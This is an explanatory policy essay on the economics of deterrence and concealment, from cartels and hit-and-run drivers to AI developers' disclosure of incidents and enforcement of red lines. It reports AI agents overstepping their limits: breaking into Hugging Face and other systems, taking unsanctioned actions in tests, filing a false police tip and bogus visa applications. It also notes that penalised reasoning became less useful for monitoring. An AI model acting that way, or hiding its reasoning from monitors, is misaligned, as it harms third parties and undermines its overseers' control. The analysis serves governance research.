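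The proof no longer works when an offender can pay once for something that helps conceal many offences. Stanley's example is a radar detector, which warns speeding drivers about police.

Suppose speeding is worth 10 to a driver on one trip and 3 on another. The police catch 20 percent of speeders who don't have a radar detector and 2 percent of those who do, and a detector costs 8. If the fine is 20, the driver does best without a detector, speeding only on the first trip. If the fine is 40, the detector is worth buying. Once he has it, his expected fine for speeding is only 0.8 per trip, so he speeds on both. A fine above 125 would make him stop speeding.

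Stanley points out that a higher fine always leaves offenders worse off and may drive some to quit, so the total number of offences can fall even if some people offend more often. But the example shows that a moderate increase can backfire. A company that has already built a secret laboratory or data centre can hide its next breach there at little extra cost.

*Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) extends Malik's model to a contest between offenders and the state, in which more effort by one side makes more effort by the other worthwhile. Langlais finds that the highest possible fine is best after all if offenders' hiding responds more to how often the state punishes than to how severely. But Langlais also finds that tougher policies lead to fewer arrests and may lead to more crimes. This doesn't contradict Stanley, who holds policing fixed. A government that raises fines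 and then cuts its police budget, as Becker's reasoning encourages, could easily end up with fewer arrests and more crimes.

According to Langlais, society may nevertheless end up closer to the ideal number of crimes. That ideal allows some crimes, because economists usually count the offender's gain as a benefit and accept an offence when the gain exceeds the harm. It is therefore of little use to people who want a prohibition without exceptions.

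### Why higher fines might help a cartel

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to charge more than they could if they competed. *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) shows that a higher fine can increase this overcharge, but only if the authorities run a leniency programme, which reduces the fine for companies that confess.

In one model of a price-fixing cartel, the members choose how much to overcharge and how much to spend on hiding. The cartel lasts only while no member would gain by betraying it. Without leniency for members who report the cartel, a member betrays it by cutting prices and taking the others' customers, which becomes more tempting as the overcharge grows. A higher fine makes membership less valuable, so the members have to lower the overcharge to keep each other loyal.

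Leniency gives cartel members another way out by letting them confess. If the authorities confiscate the illegal profit from anyone they catch, including those who confess, the size of the overcharge doesn't affect how tempting it is to confess. Members can then respond to a higher fine by hiding better, which makes staying in the cartel more attractive. Since this makes them less likely to get caught, they can charge more. Leniency can also help members punish one another, because they can all threaten to confess as soon as one of them cuts prices.

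The result depends heavily on how lawmakers raise the fine. Raising every cartel's fine by the same amount may increase the overcharge, while making the fine rise more steeply with the overcharge reduces it. Higher fines are also less likely to increase the overcharge when companies can keep their illegal profits after detection, because a larger overcharge then makes betraying the cartel more rewarding. Lawmakers who want a rule to be absolute might set one large penalty for any breach, which in this model is riskier than a penalty that rises with the overcharge.

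Jensen and colleagues also question the common view that only the first company to confess should get leniency, which is the American rule. They suggest that the European Union's broader programme might destabilise cartels more effectively, but their paper contains no data on overcharges, so it shows only that the effect is possible. The paper also describes how cartel members hide by using private email accounts, unregistered phones and encrypted messages, not involving secretaries, and meeting abroad, often in Switzerland. Observers say these methods have become more elaborate as enforcement in Europe and the United States has grown tougher, which Malik's model would predict.

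### Punishing the cover-up

If harsher penalties lead violators to hide, lawmakers might reasonably punish the hiding too. The United States did this after a series of accounting scandals. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of July 2002 broadened the definition of obstruction of justice, and in January 2003 the Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantial obstruction.

Sanchirico thinks such penalties are a poor way to discourage concealment. A manager who faces a longer sentence for deleting files may delete fewer of them, but if he deletes some, he has more reason to hide the deletion. Sanchirico describes this effect as encouragement to "do more to avoid detection of your detection avoidance". Adding a penalty for hiding the deletion would create the same problem again. The manager could also avoid the penalty entirely by never writing down anything incriminating. Convictions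 for obstruction may also be overturned. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 for destroying documents about its client Enron, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were too broad.

Sanchirico recommends designing investigations to make hiding harder to do well. People forget details and make mistakes, and conspirators have trouble trusting each other. Questioning witnesses separately is a familiar way to exploit both weaknesses, since each has to remember a false story and hope the others stick to it.

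In the earlier example, suppose that better procedures make each unit of hiding only a quarter as effective, so that p(a) = 0.5/(1 + a/4). At a fine of 8, offenders no longer hide. The police catch half of them instead of a quarter, and the total cost of offending rises from 3 to 4. At a fine of 32, the police catch a quarter instead of an eighth, and the cost rises from 7 to 12. Making concealment less effective therefore improves both deterrence and detection, whereas raising the fine improves deterrence but makes violators harder to find.

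### A lower penalty for those who report themselves

Reducing the penalty for violators who report themselves can also make violations visible. In the version of Kaplow and Shavell's model published in 1994, violators who report themselves also avoid an inspection.

Suppose 100 factories each have a 10 percent chance of being inspected, and the fine for polluting a river is 1,000. A polluter's expected fine is then 100. Twenty factories pollute. Without self-reporting, inspectors visit ten factories and on average catch two polluters. If the government offers a penalty of 99 to any factory that reports itself, all twenty should report, because 99 is less than 100. Polluting still costs a factory almost as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes. Inspectors now have to visit only eight of the other 80 factories to keep the chance of inspection at 10 percent, and the authorities know about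 twenty polluters instead of two.

Factory owners who dislike risk benefit too, since they pay a known sum instead of risking a large fine. Kaplow and Shavell find that, with self-reporting, some inspection is always worth its cost, even where inspections are so expensive that a government would otherwise do none. They add that the advantages of self-reporting depend on the method of enforcement and could be larger than in their model or absent.

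The calculation changes if offenders can pay to hide. Robert Innes analysed self-reporting combined with hiding in 2001, in one of the few earlier works on avoidance that Sanchirico cites. In the example with a fine of 8, a violator who hides pays 1 for secrecy and expects to pay 2 in fines, for a total of 3. Charging violators who report themselves only 2 would make offending cheaper than before and weaken deterrence. Charging them just under 3 would still encourage reporting without weakening deterrence, and would save them the effort of hiding.

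Self-reporting can therefore restore part of Becker's case for high fines. At a fine of 32, the 30 remaining offenders would each report themselves in return for a penalty slightly below 7, and none would waste 3 units on hiding. The large fine would be a threat that the authorities rarely had to carry out.

All this depends on a real chance of getting caught. If the chance that inspectors find a polluter falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected fine falls from 100 to 1, and the reporting penalty has to fall below 1. Reporting also has costs that the government doesn't control, such as lawyers' bills and lost customers. If these come to 5, even a full pardon won't persuade a factory to report. The government would have to pay it more than 4, and rewarding factories for admitting pollution would encourage them to pollute. Athletes are in a similar position when confessing would bring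 a longer ban than they can expect from staying silent.

Offering a smaller penalty for self-reporting works less well when the violation is ongoing, because reporting it usually means stopping. A factory that expects to save another 500 by polluting for several more years will ignore a discount of 100. Discounts work better for finished acts, where the gain is already secure. That is a serious weakness for a ban meant to stop an activity early.

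### Immunity for pilots' mistakes

American aviation has had a reporting system with immunity since 1975. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the government created it after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in the industry were not sharing information. The current rules are in a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

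Pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the information. It also time-stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter, returns it, and normally keeps no copy. The FAA promises not to ask for reporters' identities or use the reports in enforcement, and says no breach of confidentiality has occurred while NASA has managed the system.

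If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still investigate and record a finding. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of the rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

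The returned slip provides the proof. AOPA says that pilots often file reports to secure this protection.

A pilot who reports a mistake doesn't tell the regulator who made it, whereas a factory that reports pollution identifies itself. Filing is free and protects the pilot if somebody else reports the mistake, so even a small chance of that is reason enough to file. This partly solves the problem of low detection. The disadvantage is that the regulator learns only what went wrong, which helps it improve procedures but not stop a particular person.

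A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule gets no immunity under NASA's reporting system. NASA also warns people not to use the system to report accidents or crimes, because it forwards those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The system therefore shows that people will report honest mistakes when doing so is safe, but not whether deliberate violators would do the same. Someone in He Jiankui's position would not qualify for immunity.

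### Drivers who stay and drivers who flee

The best field evidence on harsher penalties and hiding comes from road accidents. A drunk driver who hits someone can stay and probably face a breath test, or flee and hope nobody identifies the car. By the time the police find a driver who fled, the alcohol may have left their blood. French and Gumus (2024), in *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?*, describe a Florida driver who killed a cyclist in 2012 and turned himself in 17 hours later. The police found evidence that he had been drinking, but too much time had passed for a reliable test.

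Researchers can see that an accident happened even when the driver has fled, so they don't have to guess the number of secret offences the way they do with doping.

Theroux and Umbeck studied Ohio after it toughened its drink-driving law in the early 1980s. Time reported that they analysed 500,000 accidents between January 1982 and June 1983. Alcohol-related accidents fell by 20 percent, but hit-and-runs by intoxicated drivers rose by 8 percent. If both counts cover the same kinds of accident, the share of drunk drivers who fled after an accident rose by about a third. Theroux and Umbeck also found some evidence that drunk drivers had become more likely to offer bribes to avoid arrest.

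Taken at face value, these figures show both deterrence and hiding, as in Malik's model. But the study compares one state before and after a law, so other changes in Ohio could have affected the result. Fleeing also distorts the data, because police who never find a driver may not know that the accident involved alcohol. Some of the 20 percent fall could therefore come from drunk drivers who got away.

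French and Gumus used a stronger design. They studied all 50 states from 1982 to 2008, when states were lowering the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers, usually from 0.10 to 0.08 percent. Eighteen states had made the change by 2000. The other 32 followed after Congress threatened to cut their highway funding, so they were less likely to be responding to local accident trends. French and Gumus compared each state with itself over time, controlling for nationwide changes, a separate trend in each state and other traffic laws.

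After a state adopted the lower limit, hit-and-run deaths were 8.3 percent higher than the model would otherwise predict. Other traffic deaths did not rise similarly, so a general increase in dangerous driving probably does not explain the result. The effect was larger in cities and at weekends, when hit-and-runs are more common. The average state had about 32 hit-and-run deaths a year, so the increase amounts to two or three more deaths per state each year.

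The estimate is not very stable. In an earlier version using data from 1990 to 2010, French and Gumus put the effect at 13 to 16 percent. The lower limit applied the existing penalty to more drivers rather than making it heavier. It may also have led the police to enforce traffic laws more strictly in general, which would give people with suspended licences a reason to flee even when sober. The number of deaths is an imperfect measure of how many drivers fled, because victims are more likely to die when nobody calls for help.

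Evidence from other countries is weaker but consistent with this. French and Gumus cite Japanese researchers who suspected, but did not test, that strict drink-driving laws introduced between 2002 and 2007 had contributed to a rise in hit-and-runs. In British interviews, some drivers who had fled said they knew that reporting the collision could lead to a drink-driving prosecution.

Castriota and Tonin (2019), in *Stay or Flee?*, tested the effect of penalties for fleeing an accident, using Italian records of more than 4.5 million accidents with deaths or injuries between 1996 and 2016. They first looked at whether drivers respond to the chance of getting caught. Because witnesses can read a number plate more easily in daylight, Castriota and Tonin compared accidents at the same time of day just before and just after the clocks changed. They also compared accidents between 6 and 8 p.m. in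 summer, when it is light, with those in winter, when it is dark. Drivers who had an accident were about 20 percent more likely to flee in the dark.

Castriota and Tonin then looked at two laws that increased the penalties for fleeing. In 2003 Italy raised the maximum sentence from three months to twelve and the maximum fine from €310 to €2,500. In 2016 it made sentences for killing or seriously injuring someone a third to two thirds longer if the driver fled, with a minimum of five years in total. Neither law had a significant effect on the share of drivers who fled. Both applied to the whole country at once, so they had no unaffected region for comparison and could test only the short-term effect. The second law took effect in the last year of their data.

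In the American and Italian results, drivers seem to respond to a stricter drink-driving law but not to a harsher penalty for running away. This makes sense if drivers consider how likely each penalty is. A drunk driver who stays is almost certain to face the drink-driving penalty, while one who flees faces the penalty for fleeing only if the police find him. If they find 30 percent of such drivers, an extra year in prison for fleeing adds only 0.3 years to the expected sentence, whereas an extra year for drink-driving adds nearly a full year for a drunk driver who stays. In the threshold model, announcers and hidden violators also differ in how likely they are to be penalized.

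Several American states have tried to remove the incentive to flee by making the penalties equal. In Texas, leaving the scene of a fatal crash carried at most ten years in prison, half the maximum for killing someone while driving drunk, until legislators closed the gap in 2013. Florida and Pennsylvania raised their minimum sentences for fleeing a fatal crash the following year. But when the penalties are equal, fleeing still carries the lower expected penalty unless the police catch everyone who flees. If they catch 30 percent, the penalty for fleeing would have to be more than three times the penalty for staying to remove the incentive. A driver might still stay for other reasons, such as conscience or the hope of saving the victim's life.

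CBS News' *Hit-And-Run Deaths Increase Despite Tougher Punishments* reports that hit-and-run deaths in the Dallas–Fort Worth area rose by 85 percent over five years, while fatal crashes of all kinds rose by 27 percent. This fits the Italian finding that harsher penalties for fleeing have little effect, but it doesn't prove that the Texas law failed, because hit-and-run deaths might have risen more without it.

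Drivers are an imperfect model for laboratories and companies. They decide within seconds, in shock and sometimes drunk, and most have no criminal record. Castriota and Tonin limit their conclusion to unplanned offences under intense time pressure. A company that plans a breach has much more time to weigh the penalty, but also more time to arrange how to hide the breach.

### Attacks that nobody claims

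Drivers gain no fame by staying at the scene of a crash, so the traffic studies can't show how penalties affect violators who want an audience. Armed groups are a closer comparison because they weigh attention against reprisals when deciding whether to claim an attack. The long fall in the share of terrorist attacks that anyone claimed is therefore some of the closest evidence on whether violators announce what they did.

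The fall could also have explanations other than fear of retaliation and changes in which groups carry out attacks. A group may stay silent, or deny an attack it carried out, because the victims' deaths would anger its own supporters. It may also claim an attack that somebody else committed. The percentages don't separate these motives. A better test would follow the same groups before and after a government became more willing to retaliate, and compare attacks with similar targets and numbers of victims.

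Even then, the penalty would differ from one a regulator imposes on a named scientist or company. A claim of responsibility usually names an organisation but not the people who planted the bomb, and a government may retaliate against the organisation without ever identifying the bombers.

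## What AI developers disclose, and what disclosure costs them

An AI developer must make disclosures under its own name, unlike the members of an armed group, so regulators know whom to investigate. Even so, developers disclosed a great deal in 2026 about dangerous things their models could do or had done. None of them admitted to crossing a binding red line, so these disclosures are only indirect evidence of how a violator would behave.

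### Capability announcements and incident reports

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. Such a statement breaks no law. By making it, a company warns people of a danger, but also tells customers and investors that it has built something exceptionally powerful, so the statement can bring an announcement gain.

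If a treaty set a red line against models that can carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, a developer that called its model Critical might be reporting its own breach. OpenAI was willing to publicise a dangerous capability while the law allowed it, much as He Jiankui was willing to talk while he expected little punishment. This doesn't show what OpenAI would do under a ban. A developer under a ban could stay silent without lying, by testing its model less thoroughly and never establishing that it had crossed the line. It could also keep using the model for its own research, and might benefit greatly without outsiders knowing.

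*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how US federal guidance from October 2026 defines one important type of incident, the "control incident", in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise its operator's controls. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.

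Incident reports bring little prestige, though a reader may infer from them that the agents are capable. They come closer than capability announcements to describing a breach of the red lines proposed for AI behaviour, such as acting outside human control. But a company that reports an incident usually says it didn't intend what happened, like a pilot who reports an honest mistake. A company that had deliberately trained a forbidden model would have to admit that it chose to do so, and the admission would probably end the project. Incident reports are therefore fairly good evidence of how developers would treat accidental breaches of a red line, but poor evidence for deliberate ones.

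### Who spoke first

The best-known incident of the year became public because its victim disclosed it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI later said that on 20 July it had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. It disclosed this the next day, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. OpenAI therefore disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

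Anthropic searched its own records and reported on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later added a fourth incident. Meta made a disclosure in August, and Google made one in September after a press report. Google and OpenAI were responding to incidents that others had already made public, while Anthropic seems to have found its cases itself.

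Some incidents became public without any developer's help. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes late-July tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute published these results itself. An independent laboratory found that agents had been probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the public record includes only incidents that someone disclosed, so nobody can use it to estimate how often such incidents happen.

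In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. It also pledged to disclose future incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI meets this deadline only if they can find out when it learned of the incident.

In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents from May, July and August. During a test on 18 July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In another test, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, then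 published a report on 9 October. The police had not known about the tip and found it in the website's records, where a filter had marked it as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)). But Anthropic told them it had discovered the tip only on 28 September, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. If so, the company took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it, so poor detection caused almost nine tenths of the delay. However, the discovery date comes from Anthropic, which would have a reason to give a late date if it wanted to appear prompt.

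Developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from companies, victims, researchers and government testers rather than from the incident reports that several jurisdictions already required.

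### What the law requires, and what it punishes

In September 2026, no general US federal law required developers to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, according to a CNA overview. A company that saw alarming behaviour in a test might not have to report it to anyone unless it involved a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or an industry-specific rule. For example, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak.

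California's SB 53 applies to frontier AI developers. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish how they assess risks such as loss of human control, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, but the threshold is high. For example, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. According to GovAI, state officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, so the most widely discussed AI incident of the year did not have to be reported in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

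The possible fines are much larger in the European Union. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and breaking the rules for these models can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a €600 million fine, whereas California's maximum for one violation would be a trivial expense. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. The threat of a larger fine may have prompted this, but OpenAI had also told the public, so notifying officials revealed little more.

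The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead the public about the safety of their products, for instance by concealing known weaknesses. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI developers. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

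Within a day of Anthropic's October report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Donald Trump had set up on 4 October, said that all developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation and said it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. But the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The federal guidance that defines control incidents is also voluntary.

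The task force had not finished its reporting standards by mid-November. It has 120 days to send its recommendations to Trump (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so they are due in about February 2027. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So in early December the federal government was demanding prompt disclosure but had no AI-specific fine to enforce it.

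Most of these rules punish silence or false statements more clearly than they punish the incident itself. A developer breaks California's reporting duty by failing to tell the state about an incident, and the FTC's authority over deception concerns what companies tell consumers. The EU's rules also cover how developers manage risk, so an incident could expose a failure there. Reporting still carries legal risk, because US prosecutors could argue under existing cybercrime laws that a developer had recklessly allowed its system to commit an offence. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would find very useful.

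### What 307 incidents left in company filings

Companies already have to inform investors about bad news. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often known AI incidents appear in the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

Chincholikar and Chawla started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026, drawn mainly from news reports. They looked for incidents in which the developer or user of the AI system was a US-listed domestic company, or belonged to one. They excluded private companies, foreign listings, companies no longer listed and cases where they could not identify the organisation with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, more than half of them at Alphabet and Meta.

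For each incident they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the following 12 months. They looked for the name of the product or event, the type of technology and the type of harm. They then classified the most specific passage they found:

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
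| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The disclosures therefore referred specifically to only seven incidents. Of the 278 incidents matched to general language, only 84 had a passage that fit both the technology and the harm. For example, a company might warn that its AI products could produce inaccurate results without mentioning a case in which they had.

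The seven disclosures tended to involve large sums or formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million connected with its driverless-car company Cruise. Companies specifically disclosed two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, which is not a detectable difference. But with so few disclosures, the test would probably have missed even a threefold difference.

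The low total holds up well. Extending the search to 24 months found no more disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that the search had missed, though with a sample that size they can't rule out having missed up to about 7 percent. The classification of the three legal consequences is less certain, and a stricter reading would reduce the total from seven to five. Neither correction would change the overall finding.

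The study doesn't show that companies hid 300 incidents, though. The news media had already reported most of them, and the law requires companies to tell investors only about material events. Many of the incidents may have been too small to be material to companies as large as Alphabet. The study also didn't search press releases, company blogs or calls with investors. It leaves out incidents that never reached the news, which are the ones a company could have hidden. It also doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, because they were private companies.

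A general duty of disclosure achieves little when the company decides what is important enough to report. A red line against a dangerous experiment could have the same problem, because an experiment that hurts nobody and costs little may never seem material to investors.

A separate November study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), used an easier test. A company's filings passed if they mentioned the type of risk behind an incident, before or after it happened, even if they didn't mention the incident itself. With risks sorted into seven broad categories, filings never mentioned the relevant category in 42 percent of cases. Even when any mention of AI harm counted, 26 percent of incidents had no match. The two studies measure different things, but in both, filings are a poor record of what went wrong.

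### The warning that punishment will silence companies

Two days after OpenAI's July disclosure, members of Congress introduced two bills that would tighten control of powerful AI systems. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, thinks harsh rules could make developers less open. He told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because they feared reports would "automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns". His colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, where companies often learn of a defect before anyone else can. He thinks companies need both incentives to report and credible consequences if they fail to act.

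Laseter offers a prediction, not data, but it agrees with the theory of self-reporting. A few invented numbers show when it should hold. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company 20 in lost trust and legal fees, and that exposure by somebody else would cost it 50. It should report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20/50, or 40 percent. New rules can move that threshold in either direction:

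| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of exposure by others | The company reports if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal penalty | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Penalty of 30 for the incident | 50 | 80 | 62.5% |
| Penalty of 30 for concealing it | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Loss of a product worth 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,050 | 97% |

A penalty for the incident itself makes silence more attractive, because a company that reports is certain to be penalized. A penalty for concealment makes silence less attractive, but it also gives those who still conceal a reason to do it better, as Sanchirico warned about obstruction. Companies may have kept disclosing in 2026 partly because the legal threats they faced were mostly for concealing or misrepresenting what had happened.

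The last row is closest to a deliberate breach of a red line. If reporting means giving up the forbidden model, the company has reason to report only if exposure is almost certain anyway. A developer could therefore be open about a false police tip and still hide a banned training run.

The task force seems to have accepted part of Laseter's argument. At its meeting on 12 November, officials urged government agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. They said the existing standards might discourage companies from sharing information, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. This was a change from October, when the task force threatened developers with unspecified consequences.

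It is unclear who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. CNA reports that officials discussed helping providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward without fear of legal consequences. Under those versions, Hugging Face might have been protected in July but OpenAI might not. The change also shows only that officials believe fear of legal consequences discourages reporting. They may be right, or companies may have persuaded them of a claim that suits them.

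Lemieux and Abouzeid mention a related result from AI research. When experimenters penalised what a model wrote in its visible reasoning, the reasoning became less useful for monitoring the model. This resembles the argument that punishment can lead to hiding, but the model changed through training, not by weighing a fine against its reputation as a company might. The result supports the narrower point that penalising what observers can see may change only what they see.

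The October disclosures are the main evidence against Laseter's warning. By then Congress had bills before it, the FTC had confirmed its investigation and the White House had created its task force. Anthropic still reported two incidents that the affected agencies hadn't noticed. If official scrutiny easily silenced developers, it would probably have kept these incidents to itself. It also said it would report new ones as it found them.

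But Anthropic's October disclosures are limited evidence, because the company made them before the White House demanded prompt reporting and before the FTC sent its subpoenas. They show that a developer would disclose during an investigation, but not whether one would do so after seeing what happened to others that had. Other developers have now watched a company report itself, receive public criticism from the police and get a subpoena a week later. The subpoena may have been unrelated to the report, since the investigation was already under way and OpenAI was subpoenaed too, but an executive deciding whether to disclose something might still see a connection.

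The incidents were also fairly harmless. The State Department processed none of the applications, and the false tip never reached a detective. Anthropic's decision to report them suggests a low threshold for disclosure, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the company would report an incident that could force it to withdraw a product.

### Why developers kept disclosing

Fear that somebody else would expose the incident explains some disclosures better than others. It fits OpenAI's disclosure in July, because Hugging Face was investigating the attack, and Google's in September, because the press had already reported on it. It fits Anthropic's October report less well, because the police and the State Department had evidence in their records but apparently didn't know what it meant. But Anthropic discovered the false tip two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation, and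 it may have expected investigators to read its internal records eventually. Employees could also have revealed the incident.

Commercial motives for disclosure are also plausible. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors who buy without knowing about a serious problem may sue when they learn of it. A company that competes on its reputation for safety may gain from being the first to admit a fault. OpenAI's promised deadline could pressure competitors to match it. A report that an agent did something unexpected can still impress customers who want capable agents.

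Developers may also disclose to prevent harm. Anthropic wrote that the behaviour it reported had limited effects but could do much more damage as models become more powerful. That is a good reason to tell other developers and the government. But a company acting from fear or for commercial advantage would probably write the same thing, so readers can infer little about a company's motive from the wording of its report. People within one company may also support the same disclosure for different reasons.

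How developers would respond to a red line depends on why they disclose. If they mainly fear exposure, they will stop reporting breaches that they think nobody else can find. If they want to attract customers and investors, they will stop when the penalty outweighs the goodwill they gain. Only developers who care about safety for its own sake are likely to keep reporting breaches when doing so hurts them and the breach is easy to hide, and even they might prefer to fix it quietly.

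Comparing incidents that outsiders could detect with incidents that stayed inside the company would help separate these explanations. A company that fears exposure would probably report the first group far more often than the second. One that mainly wants to prevent harm would probably report both, as long as people could learn similar lessons from them. The federal definition of a control incident covers both groups, so companies could classify them the same way. But the comparison requires a count of incidents that doesn't come from the companies' own reports. Someone would have to search a random sample of training and test records for incidents, as anti-doping researchers looked beyond positive drug tests.

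The external auditors the companies have agreed to hire could collect such data. They could also check when someone at the company first noticed each incident, when managers heard of it and when a journalist, researcher or victim first contacted the company. If most disclosures came within days of an outside enquiry, fear of exposure would be the most likely explanation. If they clustered around product launches or share sales, commercial motives would seem more important. The milestones announced on 3 December don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

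The proposed 12 months of limited liability might provide another test, if agencies adopt it and it covers developers. A jump in reports of old incidents during that period would suggest that developers had withheld them for fear of legal consequences. A rise in reports of new incidents would be harder to interpret, because developers are deploying more agents and monitoring them better. Company filings could also help, because *Whose Risks Count?* has a category for risks that a company mentioned before an incident but not afterwards. If more risks fell into that category after a new penalty came into force, while auditors kept finding the same number of incidents, companies would probably be saying less about problems they still had.

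## Enforcing AI red lines against violators who hide

A developer that deliberately trains a forbidden model has far less reason to talk about it than one whose agent misbehaves in a test. A developer considering such a model might train it in secret or not at all, depending largely on how much the model would be worth to a company that can't mention it.

### What a forbidden model is worth in secret

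A hidden model that crosses a red line could be worth a great deal to the company that built it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could keep its most advanced systems to itself for long periods and use them to speed up its own research. Each system would help build the next while people oversaw less and less of the work, and outside regulators might see none of it. The company could also earn money from the model without revealing it, for example by using it to write software or train a weaker, lawful model, and selling the results.

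Some gains from a violation do depend on other people knowing about it. A frontier developer needs investors, researchers and customers, and it can attract all three more easily if it is known to have the most capable system. It could tell a few investors in confidence, but any of them could then tell the authorities.

Violators of a red line against offering a certain product will therefore mostly have a large announcement gain, because it is hard to sell a product without publicizing it. Violators of a red line against training a certain model, or using it internally, will mostly have a large hidden gain. States can have either kind of gain. A tool for breaking into an adversary's networks works best if the adversary doesn't know about it, but a weapon can deter an attack only if the other side suspects that it exists.

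### Doubling the penalty or doubling detection

In a hypothetical example of the threshold model, with invented numbers, a forbidden AI model is worth 60 to a developer in secret (V) and another 40 if the developer can show it off (A). Hiding it lowers its value by 10 (c), because the developer has to disguise its computer use and tell only a few employees. A violator who announces the breach is certain to be punished, while one who hides has a 10 percent chance of punishment.

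This developer starts hiding at a penalty of about 56 and gives up only above 500. Starting from a light penalty of 40 or a heavy one of 200, lawmakers can double the penalty, the chance of detection, or both:

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Announce | Hide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 60 | 46 | announce |
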